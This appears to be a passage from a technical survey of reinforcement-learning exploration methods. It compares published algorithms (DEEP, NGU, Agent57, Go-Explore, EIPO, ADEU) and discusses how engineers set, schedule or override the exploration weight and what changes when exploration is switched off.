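Schäfer and colleagues report that DeRL's actor-critic versions reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best additive agents on DeepSea 24, Hallway 20-0 and Hallway 30-30. They had no such advantage on most of the other tasks. Averaged over training, the best additive agent did at least as well as the best DeRL agent on nine of the eleven tasks. This comparison somewhat favors the additive design because it takes the best of ten additive agents but of only six DeRL agents, and results varied widely between runs.

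The DQN version did well on DeepSea but failed on every Hallway task. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that DeRL's results are inconsistent because of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations and actions in the training data and those that arise when the task policy itself acts. This mismatch is likely in Hallway, since an explorer that keeps moving records few examples of staying at the goal.

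### DEEP

Whitney and colleagues use the task policy to help collect the data. DEEP (Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies) trains both policies from one replay buffer. The task policy learns from the stored task rewards. The exploration policy learns from the bonus alone, which the algorithm recalculates whenever it uses a stored move, so the bonus is never out of date. To choose an action during training, the agent multiplies the probabilities that the two policies give each action, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

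Suppose the delivery robot is in the hall, its task policy favours the near desk and its exploration policy favours the cupboard:

| Action | Task policy | Exploration policy | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near desk | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Corridor | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Cupboard | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The robot usually takes the corridor, although neither policy prefers it. An engineer can run either policy alone, as DEEP does with the task policy in tests, but neither run reproduces the behaviour that generated the training data. To find out what the robot did during training, a supervisor has to look at the recorded trajectories or run the two policies together.

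DEEP has no explicit κ, but its version for discrete actions contains an equivalent. Both policies there are softmax policies, with temperatures τ for the task and τₑ for exploration. Multiplying exp(Q/τ) by exp(U/τₑ) gives

exp( [Q + (τ/τₑ)U] / τ )

The exploration policy is a softmax over Q + κU, with κ = τ/τₑ. Raising the exploration temperature τₑ lowers κ and so reduces exploration. At a very high τₑ, the robot follows its task policy. Changing τₑ does not change the target for the task value, because that target assumes later actions come from the task policy.

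For continuous actions, the agent draws a few candidates from the task policy and picks one with probability proportional to its probability under the exploration policy. An action that the task policy proposes once in a thousand draws will appear among four candidates only about 0.4% of the time. Whitney and colleagues suggest that this may keep the behaviour close enough to the task policy to be useful. Choosing actions this way does not make exploration safe, because an untrained task policy may often propose harmful actions. The method also needs a task policy with some randomness, because otherwise all the candidates would be the same.

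Whitney and colleagues tested DEEP on four simulated control tasks from a standard collection, with eight runs per setting. The original tasks need little directed exploration, because they start the agent in varied positions or reward gradual progress. They therefore also made a harder version of each task, with restricted starting positions and sparse rewards. They compared DEEP with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that explores only by keeping its policy random, and with the same algorithm plus an additive bonus.

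On the original tasks, DEEP matched or slightly beat soft actor-critic, while the additive bonus made performance much worse on two of the four. On the harder versions, DEEP learned fastest, and the additive bonus helped on two and hurt on the other two. But directed exploration can be slower than random movement. When the researchers placed a very small goal close to the start of a corridor, soft actor-critic found it sooner than DEEP.

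Whitney and colleagues also built an agent that learned a separate value for each reward, Q and U, but trained one policy to maximise their sum. It never outperformed the additive agent. Separate values alone therefore did not speed up learning in these tasks, though they may still help an engineer who wants to change κ. *Reward Prediction Error as an Exploration Objective in Deep RL* (2019) had earlier tested two policies with shared replay data, and also found that removing the separation either substantially reduced performance or stopped the agent from learning.

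### Never Give Up

In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained an agent, NGU, that uses one neural network for many policies. The network takes the weight κ as an input and estimates the value of each action for that κ. The standard version learns 32 policies, with κ ranging from 0 to 0.3. During training, usually 256 copies of the agent, called actors, play separate copies of the game at once. Each actor follows the policy for one fixed κ, with some random moves added, so all the policies act in the game. Afterwards, an engineer can run any of them alone, including the task policy at κ = 0.

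NGU needs a separate task policy because its exploration reward does not fade. The reward is high for states that the agent has not yet visited in the current episode, even if it visited them in thousands of earlier episodes. This keeps the agent exploring the whole environment, but a policy trained on the reward would never stop exploring to focus on the task.

The intermediate policies were also useful. The exploring and task-only policies may behave very differently, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argue that a smooth range between them makes training more efficient. On the game *Pitfall!*, an agent with only two policies scored about −2, while the agent with 32 scored about 8,400. NGU was the first agent to score above zero on this game without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features. It also beat the human benchmark on 51 of 57 Atari games in early 2020. Agent57 surpassed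 that result within months by learning to choose among such policies.

On *Pong*, NGU did much better with a separate task-only policy. With a single policy at κ = 0.3, it scored −9.4, which means it usually lost. The full agent, tested at κ = 0, scored 19.6 out of a possible 21. But on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the task policy. Reaching the second level requires a long series of moves that bring no immediate reward, and the task policy had not learned to value them. A supervisor who switches such an agent to κ = 0 stops it from seeking novelty but may also make it worse at the task.

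Sharing one network also had a drawback. NGU scored 533 on *Breakout* and about 69,000 on *Beam Rider*, compared with 838 and 188,000 for R2D2, the agent it was based on. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that what the network learned from the exploration reward interfered with the task policy. Agent57's separate networks addressed this problem, but the separation may matter less when training is more stable. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that, in a successor to Agent57, a single output for the weighted sum performed about as well as separate outputs for Q and U. The successor still learned a different set of values for each κ.

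NGU largely avoids DeRL's mismatch because, by default, each policy trains only on data from actors with the same weight κ. When the researchers drew half of each policy's training data from actors with other weights, average performance on hard-exploration games fell slightly. But to get this matching data, engineers must let the task policy act during training alongside all the exploring policies.

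### Learning from another policy's data

A neural network estimates the value of a rarely tried action by generalising from more familiar ones, and some of these estimates will be too high. Suppose the robot's data contain thousands of trips down the corridor and almost none down a ramp to the loading bay. The ramp doesn't lead to the robot's goal, but the network estimates its value at 12, above the corridor's 9, so a task policy that picks the highest estimate will choose the ramp. If the task policy collected its own data, a few trips down the ramp would lower the estimate. When an exploration policy collects the data and has already stopped trying the ramp, the error can persist.

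Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney isolated this problem with "tandem" experiments in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An active agent plays a game and learns from its experience. A passive agent with the same design trains on the same data in the same order, but starts from different random weights and acts only in tests. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that was enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average.

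In a second experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the difference in starting weights. They trained an agent, copied it and froze the original's weights. The original kept playing to generate data, and they continued training the copy on that data. Although the copy started with the same good policy as the original, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap between the two agents. Q-learning builds each estimate on other estimates, so errors can spread, but giving the passive agent its partner's learning targets closed only a small part of the gap. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Wider networks reduced the gap in small control tasks, which suggests that faulty generalisation contributes to it. More random actions by the active agent also helped, because the data then covered more of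 the alternatives. Letting the passive agent act helped most. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own behaviour, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

The data in these experiments came from agents that pursued task reward and made occasional random moves. A dedicated explorer collects more varied data, which could make passive learning easier. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined this with agents that learn a model of their environment and train their policies inside it. On 31 simulated tasks, passive agents again often did worse than active ones. A passive agent's policy learned to exploit errors in its model, and the agent then reached unfamiliar states in the real task and could not recover.

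Training on an explorer's data reduced the problem. The explorer was an active agent that also trained a task policy, and passive agents trained on its data generally did better than that policy. But on two difficult tasks, making a four-legged robot run and moving an object with a robot arm, agents trained on pure exploration data did much worse than agents trained on task-directed data. Much of the exploration data was irrelevant to the task. Mixing exploration and task rewards for the data-gathering policy improved results on the running task, though the best mixture varied between tasks.

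Chen and colleagues also found that about 10% self-generated data was enough to restore the performance of the active agent. In another version, the agent collected its own data only when its model's error on the policy's test runs exceeded 1.35 times the error on the training data. This agent needed about 6% self-generated data on average. An engineer could use the same ratio as a warning that the task policy has reached situations unlike those in the training data. The warning can be a false alarm, because a model can predict poorly in ways that do not affect the task.

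If engineers want to keep the task policy out of data collection, they can try to keep the two policies similar. Importance weights alone are not enough. If the exploration policy takes an action once in a thousand times and the task policy takes it half the time, each example gets a weight of 500, and a single unusual example can destabilize training. If the exploration policy never takes the action, there are no examples to reweight. Schäfer and colleagues found that unstable weights coincided with some of the drops in DeRL's returns, and limiting the size of the weights gave similar results.

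They then added a penalty for divergence between the policies:

α Σₐ π_task(a|s) [log π_task(a|s) − log π_explore(a|s)]

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policies are identical. Suppose the task policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is about 0.37 if the exploration policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, and about 3.8 if it gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The coefficient α sets the weight of the penalty.

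The penalty kept the policies close and made returns less variable on both tasks tested, DeepSea 10 and Hallway 20-20. It worked even when the exploration policy learned from the bonus alone, which otherwise makes the policies diverge further. Engineers can apply the penalty to either policy, and the choice matters for control. A penalty on the task policy pulls it towards the exploration policy's behaviour, so it no longer trains on task reward alone. If engineers penalise the exploration policy instead (swapping the two policies in the formula), the task policy still trains only on task reward, but the exploration policy has less freedom to try unfamiliar actions.

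Whichever remedy they choose, engineers still have to find out whether the task policy works well. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a standard pole-balancing task, found that learning and exploration can largely be separated if the data include enough successful attempts. It was harder to identify the best policy, or the right time to stop training, without running the policies. A task policy that has never acted may look good on the explorer's data and still fail on its first run, so a supervisor should treat that run as a trial.

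### Exploring first and training a policy afterwards

Exploration doesn't need a learned policy. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) describes Go-Explore, which searches for good trajectories first and trains a policy on them later. It keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping similar ones together. It repeatedly picks a promising state, restores the simulator to that state, takes random actions from there and adds anything new to the archive. Restoring the simulator returns it directly to distant states, which ordinary agents often fail to get back to because they keep exploring on the way.

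The search produces action sequences that would fail if the environment behaved slightly differently, so Go-Explore uses the best ones as demonstrations for a learning agent. The agent starts near the end of a demonstration, where success is close, and starts progressively earlier as it improves. Only this second stage produces a policy that engineers can run on its own.

Go-Explore's trained policies beat the average human score on each of eleven difficult Atari games. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, they succeeded in 99% of trials. An agent with a count-based bonus never found a reward in the robot task, even after training on a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used.

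*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaced the archive with a tree search guided by uncertainty. The method, GowU, runs a group of simulator copies in parallel, each taking short bursts of mostly repeated random actions. When a copy fails, for example by losing a life, it restarts from the surviving copy with the highest reward so far. Ties go to the copy in the least familiar state. If every copy fails, they all go back to earlier points in the tree. The search keeps only the sequences of states and discards the actions. A second stage then trains a policy by working backwards, as in Go-Explore, using only the original task reward.

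| Game | Go-Explore | GowU, search stage | GowU, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| *Venture* | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The table shows results for Go-Explore's trained policies without game-specific knowledge. When Ecoffet and colleagues supplied such knowledge, including room numbers and coordinates, Go-Explore scored 102,571 on *Pitfall!* and over 1.7 million on *Montezuma's Revenge*. GowU also solved three robotic hand tasks and a maze from camera images, with success rates between 95% and 100%. Its designers gave the search some help, such as an extra reward when the hand first touched the right object. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies a similar sequence to language models, first training explorers with a novelty bonus and then training a separate model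 on the explorers' best answers.

Both search methods depend on restoring earlier states, which is easy in a simulator and often impractical with a physical robot. In a simulator, designers can rule out unwanted behavior directly by defining failure states. Mhammedi and Cohan added one in *Montezuma's Revenge* to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug. A copy still has to enter a failure state before the search abandons it, which is harmless only because it happens in a simulator.

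Because the stages are separate, people can also examine the discovered trajectories before any policy learns from them, and leave out any they don't want used. This check doesn't cover everything the policy will later do, because the second stage also explores, with a learning algorithm that samples actions at random to find improvements. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the trained policies scored twice as much on average as the search had, so they must have gone well beyond many of the trajectories a reviewer would have seen.

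## Changing the exploration weight during training

Separate values and separate policies let an engineer change the exploration weight κ while the agent is still learning. The engineer, or a program acting for them, has to choose a number for κ, and the same number can have almost no effect in one task and dominate in another.

### What a value of κ means

κ converts exploration reward into units of task reward, so its effect depends on the scales of both. In the earlier worked choice, action A had a task value of 0.8 and an exploration value of −3, action B had 0.5 and −1, and the agent switched to B once κ passed 0.15. Suppose the designer now pays 100 points wherever the task used to pay 1. The task values become 80 and 50, and the threshold rises to 15. At κ = 0.2 the balanced values are 79.4 and 49.8, so the agent takes A, although the job is the same as before. Raising κ to 20 restores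 the old choice. If the designer instead switches to an exploration reward that is ten times larger, κ has to be ten times smaller.

Morere and Ramos multiplied the rewards on Cliff Walking by 100 and raised the exploration parameters to match. The agent with separate values performed as well as before, but the additive agent did worse. In a small table of values, multiplying every reward and every starting estimate by 100 multiplies all later estimates by 100 and leaves every choice the same, so something that was not scaled must have caused the drop. Morere and Ramos attribute it to the starting estimates, because an additive agent has only one set, which must be optimistic about both kinds of reward. An additive agent may therefore need retuning even after an engineer has converted κ correctly.

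Engineers can rarely calculate the right exploration weight outside small grid environments. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried several weights on selected Atari games and found none that helped consistently. Making the exploration and task rewards roughly equal in size greatly improved an agent that adds them together on *James Bond*, but harmed it on *Yars' Revenge*. Researchers regard *James Bond* as easy to explore, yet a large weight worked better there than a small one.

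Small changes in the weight can also have large effects. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents, including 27 simulated marines fighting 30 opponents. On that task, a fixed weight of 0.1 did about as well as their own method, but a fixed weight of 0.3 made the team's return collapse.

If an agent keeps Q and U separate, an engineer can measure the effect of κ by counting how often Q + κU leads to a different action than Q alone. This frequency is easier to interpret than κ, and it stays comparable when someone rescales the rewards.

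### Setting κ by hand or by schedule

Engineers usually set κ by hand before training and keep it fixed. They pick the best of a few values, and testing each one requires a full training run.

Instead of keeping κ fixed, Morere and Ramos tried lowering it during the run with a decay schedule:

κ(t) = 1 / (1 + ct)

The constant c sets how fast exploration fades. If t counts episodes, the three values that Morere and Ramos tried give these weights:

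| c | κ after 10 episodes | κ after 100 | κ after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

On both Cliff Walking and Taxi, a grid in which the agent drives a passenger to a destination, the fastest decay quickly produced returns fairly close to the maximum. With c at 0.1, the agent did worse at first but later found a better policy. The slowest decay, which keeps κ almost constant, strengthened this pattern. The engineer who picks c therefore has to choose between good results soon and better results later before knowing how much there is to discover.

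A schedule also cannot respond to what happens in training. In most of the Atari games that Chen, Hong and colleagues studied, an automatic method reduced exploration over time, as a schedule would. But on *Carnival* it increased exploration late in training, and the agent's score jumped.

A program can also search for the schedule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over 15 numbers that define how the weights on three reward signals change during training. For each candidate schedule, the program trains an agent from scratch and scores it on task reward alone over 50 test episodes. After 15 generations, it keeps the best schedule. A person chooses the score and the search range, and sees the resulting weights after the search. Every candidate trains with the same random seed, so the best schedule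 may do well partly because of that seed.

### Tying κ to task performance

EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), the automatic method of Chen, Hong and colleagues, allows exploration as long as it doesn't reduce task reward. It trains two policies: a task policy on task reward alone, and a mixed policy on both task and exploration rewards. In principle, the mixed policy must earn as much task reward as the best possible task policy. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the algorithm compares the mixed policy with the current task policy.

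A multiplier α, which cannot fall below zero, enforces the comparison. The mixed policy learns from

(1 + α)r + rᵉ

which is equivalent to a κ of 1/(1 + α) when the exploration reward starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm adjusts α with

α ← α − η(J_mixed − J_task)

where η is a step size and each J is a policy's estimated task return. Suppose α is 1, so κ is 0.5, and η is 0.5. If the mixed policy earns 2 less than the task policy, α rises to 2 and κ falls to a third. If it earns 1 more, α falls to 0.5 and κ rises to two thirds.

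The two policies take turns gathering data, and the algorithm mainly improves whichever one isn't acting. It switches them when the current stage stops making progress, and updates α only after a stage that trained the mixed policy. The constraint doesn't guarantee a supervisor a minimum return, because it steers average returns over many updates, the reference policy may be poor, and any single episode can go badly.

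Chen, Hong and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that a run of one method would outscore a run of another, averaged over the games. An agent with an ordinary bonus from random network distillation beat an agent with no bonus with a probability of 0.49, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. EIPO with the same kind of bonus beat the no-bonus agent with a probability of 0.65, and it beat a linear decay schedule with a probability of 0.59. It also beat a version of DeRL that kept the two policies similar but lacked the constraint, which suggests that the constraint helped. On the games where exploration bonuses help most, however, EIPO's average was only slightly higher than the better additive agent's, well within the margin of error. With a different exploration reward, the gains were less consistent, so engineers may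 still have to tune α's starting value and step size.

Oh and colleagues use a more direct rule, which lowers κ as the team's return rises:

κ = κ_min + (κ_max − κ_min) / (1 + exp(−h(R_target − R)))

R is a running average of the return, and h sets how sharply κ changes around the target. In a task where eight agents must pass through a narrow gap, the researchers set the floor at 0.1, the ceiling at 0.5, the target at 400 and h at 0.01. The weight κ is then 0.49 when R is 0, 0.30 when R is 400 and 0.11 when R is 800.

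The rule also raises κ when the return falls. If a broken sensor made the return collapse, the agents would explore more just when a supervisor might want them to explore less. A second rule multiplies κ for each agent by a factor between 0.1 and 2, depending on how steady its exploration reward is, so one agent's weight can exceed the ceiling on κ and reach 1.0. A person who wants to limit the final weight has to cap the product of κ and this factor.

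The full method had the highest or joint-highest return on all seven tasks, with ten runs each. Its return did not differ significantly from that of a tuned fixed weight of 0.1 on either combat task, so the controller's main advantage there was that it tolerated higher weights without collapsing.

Both methods use one weight for the whole environment at any given moment, or one for each agent. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained a small network to choose a different multiplier for each state, between 0.1 and 2. The network learns to give large multipliers where a high exploration reward tends to precede a high task return. In two grid worlds with doors to open, most multipliers had dropped close to the lower limit by the end of training. In a large empty room with a single goal, they barely moved from their starting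 value of about 1. Most runs there earned no task reward, so the network had nothing to correlate with exploration. A controller that learns from task reward therefore gets little training signal when that reward is rare, which is when agents most need to explore.

### Agent57's controller

Like NGU, Agent57 has a fixed set of 32 policies, each with its own κ and discount factor. NGU gave all 32 equal time, but in Agent57 a controller chooses which one each actor follows in the next episode.

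Badia and colleagues treat the choice of policy as a bandit problem, scoring each policy by the total task reward from an episode. Each actor has its own controller, which picks a policy at random half the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound. The controller uses scores from only the last 160 episodes, because older scores go out of date as the policies change. It uses no measure of novelty or risk, and favours an exploratory policy only when that policy has recently scored well or had few trials.

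On *Hero*, a high κ with a low discount generally scored best throughout training. On *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider* and two other games, exploratory policies scored best early in training, and more task-focused ones scored best later.

Badia and colleagues also added a controller to R2D2, an agent with no exploration reward. On ten difficult games, this raised the average score by close to 20 points, with each game's score capped at 100, the human level. The controller could only vary the discount, so the gain isn't evidence about the effect of κ. Adding a controller to NGU with separate networks helped less. Because κ and the discount change together in Agent57, its results can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing a better κ.

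Even if a controller has settled on the task-only policy, the random picks mean that about 48% of that actor's training episodes will follow one of the other 31 policies. Someone overseeing the agent can only be sure that a policy won't be used by removing it from the set.

### Choosing when to explore

An agent that explores for 10% of its steps could make single random moves throughout every run or explore for long stretches at a time. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues studied this difference in *When Should Agents Explore?* (2021), using agents that switch between two modes within an episode. In exploit mode, the agent takes the action with the highest task value. In explore mode, it either moves at random or pursues only novelty.

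A blind trigger starts explore mode after a set number of steps, or with a fixed probability at each step. An informed trigger uses a signal of uncertainty. The one Pîslar and colleagues tested most compares an earlier value estimate with what has happened since:

D = | earlier value − discounted rewards since then − γᵏ × current value |

where k is the number of steps in between. Suppose the delivery robot in the hall values its position at 9, because it plans to go through the storeroom to the far desk. One step later it finds the way blocked and values its new position at 2. With no reward on the way and γ at 0.9, D is 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2. If it had reached the storeroom, worth 10, D would have been zero.

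A fixed threshold for D would be hard to set, since D depends on the size of the rewards and shrinks as the agent learns. The algorithm instead rescales D against its recent history and adjusts the chance of switching so that switches happen at a target rate, such as once in 100 steps. A bandit like Agent57's can choose the target rate, the length of each exploring period, or both, from short lists.

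Pîslar and colleagues compared these designs on seven Atari games, with three runs each. Switching within episodes gave better overall scores than mixing in single exploratory steps or choosing a mode for a whole episode. No version was best on every game, and starting each episode in explore mode reliably helped on some games and hurt on others.

They also compared a blind and an informed trigger that both explored 10% of the time, in periods of ten steps. The blind trigger spaced these periods evenly, while the informed one clustered them in some parts of the game and left long stretches without any. The informed trigger scored higher on the two games shown, *Frostbite* and *Gravitar*. Across the wider set of designs, the share of time spent exploring did not reliably predict performance.

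Pîslar and colleagues suggest that a budget for exploration time may be easier to tune than κ because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. As with E³, anyone who can see the current mode knows whether a step is exploratory. But a robot that drives normally for a while and then explores can reach places it wouldn't reach using either mode alone, so testing each mode separately would miss them.

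### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, replace the switch with a gradual change. Their framework, ADEU, draws each action from a distribution centred on what the learned policy would do:

a ~ D( π(s), g(f(s)) )

Here D is a probability distribution, f(s) measures uncertainty in state s, and g maps f(s) to a bounded value that sets the spread of D. The agent stays close to its policy in familiar states and tries more varied actions in unfamiliar ones. Designers can use visit counts, random network distillation or disagreement between several value estimates as f. The uncertainty affects only the choice of action, so it adds no bonus to the stored values.

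The idea suits tasks in which one mistake ends the run. If an agent must repeat 1,000 known steps before reaching new ground and moves at random 1% of the time, it will complete those steps without a random move about once in 23,000 attempts. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis built a 1,500-by-1,500 grid of this kind, with a single safe path surrounded by holes and rewards that grow along the path. Averaged over training, ADEU scored about 89,000, compared with 334 for ε-greedy and 393 for an additive bonus based on the same visit counts. An agent that chose actions by value plus uncertainty averaged about 36,000. That agent also found the whole path, but it needed 16,800 episodes, compared with 4,515 for ADEU. The grid closely matches the conditions under which the researchers prove that ADEU explores efficiently, so the margins would probably be smaller on most tasks.

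ADEU also did well on six simulated movement tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk. One of its two main versions had the highest average score over 15 runs on every task. In these tests, g was a sigmoid function multiplied by 0.2. Since f is never negative, the spread setting always stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. This range gives a person a firm upper limit on the spread, but it also means the agent keeps exploring a little even where it is certain.

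### What a person still decides

A person can set the exploration weight directly, or choose a target and limits for an automatic controller that adjusts it during training.

| Method | What a person sets | What the program sets |
|---|---|---|
| Manual weight | κ | Nothing |
| Decay schedule | Starting κ and decay rate | κ, from elapsed time |
| EIPO | Starting multiplier and step size | κ, from the gap between two policies' returns |
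| Oh and colleagues | Floor, ceiling, target return and sharpness | κ, from the team's recent return |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Overall strength and limits | A multiplier for each state |
| Agent57 | The menu of 32 policies | The policy for each episode |
| Pîslar and colleagues | The two modes, the trigger and the options for timing | When each mode starts and ends |
| ADEU | Uncertainty measure and maximum spread | The spread in each state |

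The controllers that learn from task return will increase exploration whenever doing so raises that return, even if it has side effects that the task reward leaves out. Neither Oh and colleagues' rule nor Nguyen and Nguyen's network lets κ reach zero, so a person who wants to switch exploration off needs a separate override. The override must take priority over the controller. Otherwise Oh and colleagues' rule would replace the person's setting at the next training update, and Agent57's controller would replace it at the next episode.

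Neither a manual nor an automatic weight determines which actions the agent will try. Suppose two delivery robots have the same task values and the same κ of 0.2. One gets its exploration values from visit counts and the other from prediction errors:

| Action | Task value | Exploration value, robot 1 | Exploration value, robot 2 | Balanced value, robot 1 | Balanced value, robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
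| Near desk | 0.8 | −3 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ramp | 0.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The first robot explores the corridor and the second drives down the ramp. If the ramp is dangerous, lowering κ to 0.1 sends both robots to the near desk, but it also stops the first robot's harmless exploration.

A penalty in the task reward does not always deter the agent, because the agent weighs it against novelty. An exploration value that is higher by 2 outweighs any penalty that lowers the task value by less than 0.4 when κ = 0.2, or by less than 2 when κ = 1. Raising κ to help a stuck agent therefore also weakens every safety penalty in the task reward.

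To test a way of handling danger separately, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis added forbidden tiles to their grid. They had ADEU reduce the spread of its actions wherever its estimate of danger, learned during training, was high. The agent then stayed close to a safe policy it had learned beforehand for the areas around those tiles.

| Agent | Average reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 210 | 0.34 |
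| Additive bonus | 267 | 0.55 |
| ADEU, uncertainty only | 59,865 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, safety cost only | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, both | 19,255 | 0.00 |

All three ADEU agents had the safe policy from the start, which probably accounts for part of their lead over the other two, so comparing the three with each other is more informative. Taking the safety cost into account eliminated the remaining violations but cut the average reward by about two thirds. It also required people to supply a safe policy and define which tiles were forbidden, and an exploration weight cannot express either of these.

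## What stops and what continues when exploration is switched off

A person with an override can set the exploration weight κ to zero at any point in training. If the agent keeps separate values for the task and for exploration, its next action then depends only on the task values. That action may still be new to the agent. It may also do the task poorly, because the task values can describe a policy the agent no longer follows, and they keep changing while training continues.

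### Stopping tests

Morere and Ramos tested the switch on two small grids. The additive agent and the agent with separate values received the same exploration reward, which was 0 the first time an agent took an action in a state and −1 every time after that.

In Cliff Walking, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off the ledge. After 30 episodes, the researchers set κ to zero and stopped all learning. The agent with separate values continued to earn high returns, but the additive agent was left with its old bonuses and its returns collapsed.

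While an additive agent of this kind is learning, each repeat of a step lowers that step's value, so the agent soon tries a neighbouring step instead. Once learning is frozen, the values stay fixed, and the agent can circle between the same few squares until the episode ends.

In a second test, Morere and Ramos stopped exploration after 20 episodes and resumed it 10 episodes later. Both agents then improved at a similar rate, so the pause did no lasting damage. A pause may do more harm to neural networks than to these small tables, because networks can lose the ability to learn from new data (loss of plasticity). *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the spread of a policy's random actions affects this loss in PPO. Narrowing the spread to reduce exploration may therefore also change how well the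 agent learns when exploration resumes.

The other grid, Taxi, is five squares by five, with walls and four special squares. In each episode, one special square holds the passenger and another is the destination. The reward is 1 for a correct drop-off and −0.1 for each wrong pick-up or drop-off. When exploration stopped after a fixed budget of 100, 300 or 500 episodes, the agents with separate values earned close to the best possible return. The additive agents failed to reach an acceptable policy with any of the three budgets.

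Morere and Ramos also used test results to decide when to stop exploration. After every training episode, the agent ran five test episodes, and exploration ended once all five returned more than 0.1.

| Agent | Runs that reached the target | Episodes needed | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0 in 10 | – | – |
| Additive bonus | 9 in 10 | 242 | −33.26 |
| Separate values | 9 in 10 | 111 | 0.08 |

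A clean delivery earns 1, so an average of 0.08 is also low. Returns varied widely even with separate values, and some episodes must have gone very badly. The additive agent had just passed five tests in a row, yet its average return was equivalent to more than 330 wrong pick-ups or drop-offs per episode.

The stopping rule makes this less surprising. The starting position, passenger and destination vary between episodes, so five tests cover only a few of the possible starts. A policy that fails from 30% of starts still has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of passing all five tests. If it takes the tests after each of ten training episodes without improving, it has an 84% chance of passing all five at least once. The first pass may well be luck, so a supervisor who stops there should test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

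Morere and Ramos introduce the Taxi tests as a way to stop learning automatically, so they probably froze these agents too. If so, the results provide little evidence about an agent that keeps learning with κ at zero.

### Why κ = 0 may not give the best task policy

If an agent has learned Q for its exploring policy, setting κ to zero can leave it with a poor plan. In the earlier example, the delivery robot turned into a side room whenever it reached the storeroom, so it learned a value of 0 for the corridor. With κ at zero, it chose the near desk, worth 2, although Q-learning would have given the corridor a value of 9.

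The exploring policy can cause this error even if it sometimes does the task. If the robot continues from the storeroom to the far desk with probability p and otherwise enters the side room, the corridor's value is 9p. When κ is zero, the robot picks the near desk if p is below about 0.22.

More learning does not necessarily correct the mistake. With κ at zero, the robot always goes to the near desk, so it never returns to the storeroom or gathers the experience that would raise its estimate of the corridor. A replay buffer can help if the robot has already learned the value of going on to the far desk. The robot can then update the corridor's value by replaying an old move, using the action it would now take in the storeroom. With a learning rate of 0.1, the corridor's estimated value exceeds the near desk's after three such updates.

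EMU-Q's refit at the end of each episode makes this kind of correction, because it uses the current policy to compute the next action in each stored move. An engineer who wants to freeze an EMU-Q agent should therefore set κ to zero, let the refit run, and then stop the updates.

### Policy churn

An agent with κ at zero keeps changing which action it ranks highest while training continues. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so an update based on a few moves can alter the values everywhere. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by comparing an agent's network before and after a single update. They counted how often the two versions ranked different actions highest in states taken from the replay buffer. They tested 15 Atari games, with three runs of each.

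On average, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a refined version of the deep Q-network (DQN), and in about 6% for R2D2. An agent like DQN makes about ten million updates during training, so its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, while the measured figure was about one.

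Much of this change does not affect the score. Late in training on *Pong*, after performance had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. In *Catch*, a small game where a paddle must catch a falling ball, most of the late changes happened while the ball was still high and the exact move mattered little. A supervisor still cannot assume that such changes are harmless, because two routes can earn the same task reward but cause different amounts of damage that the reward does not measure.

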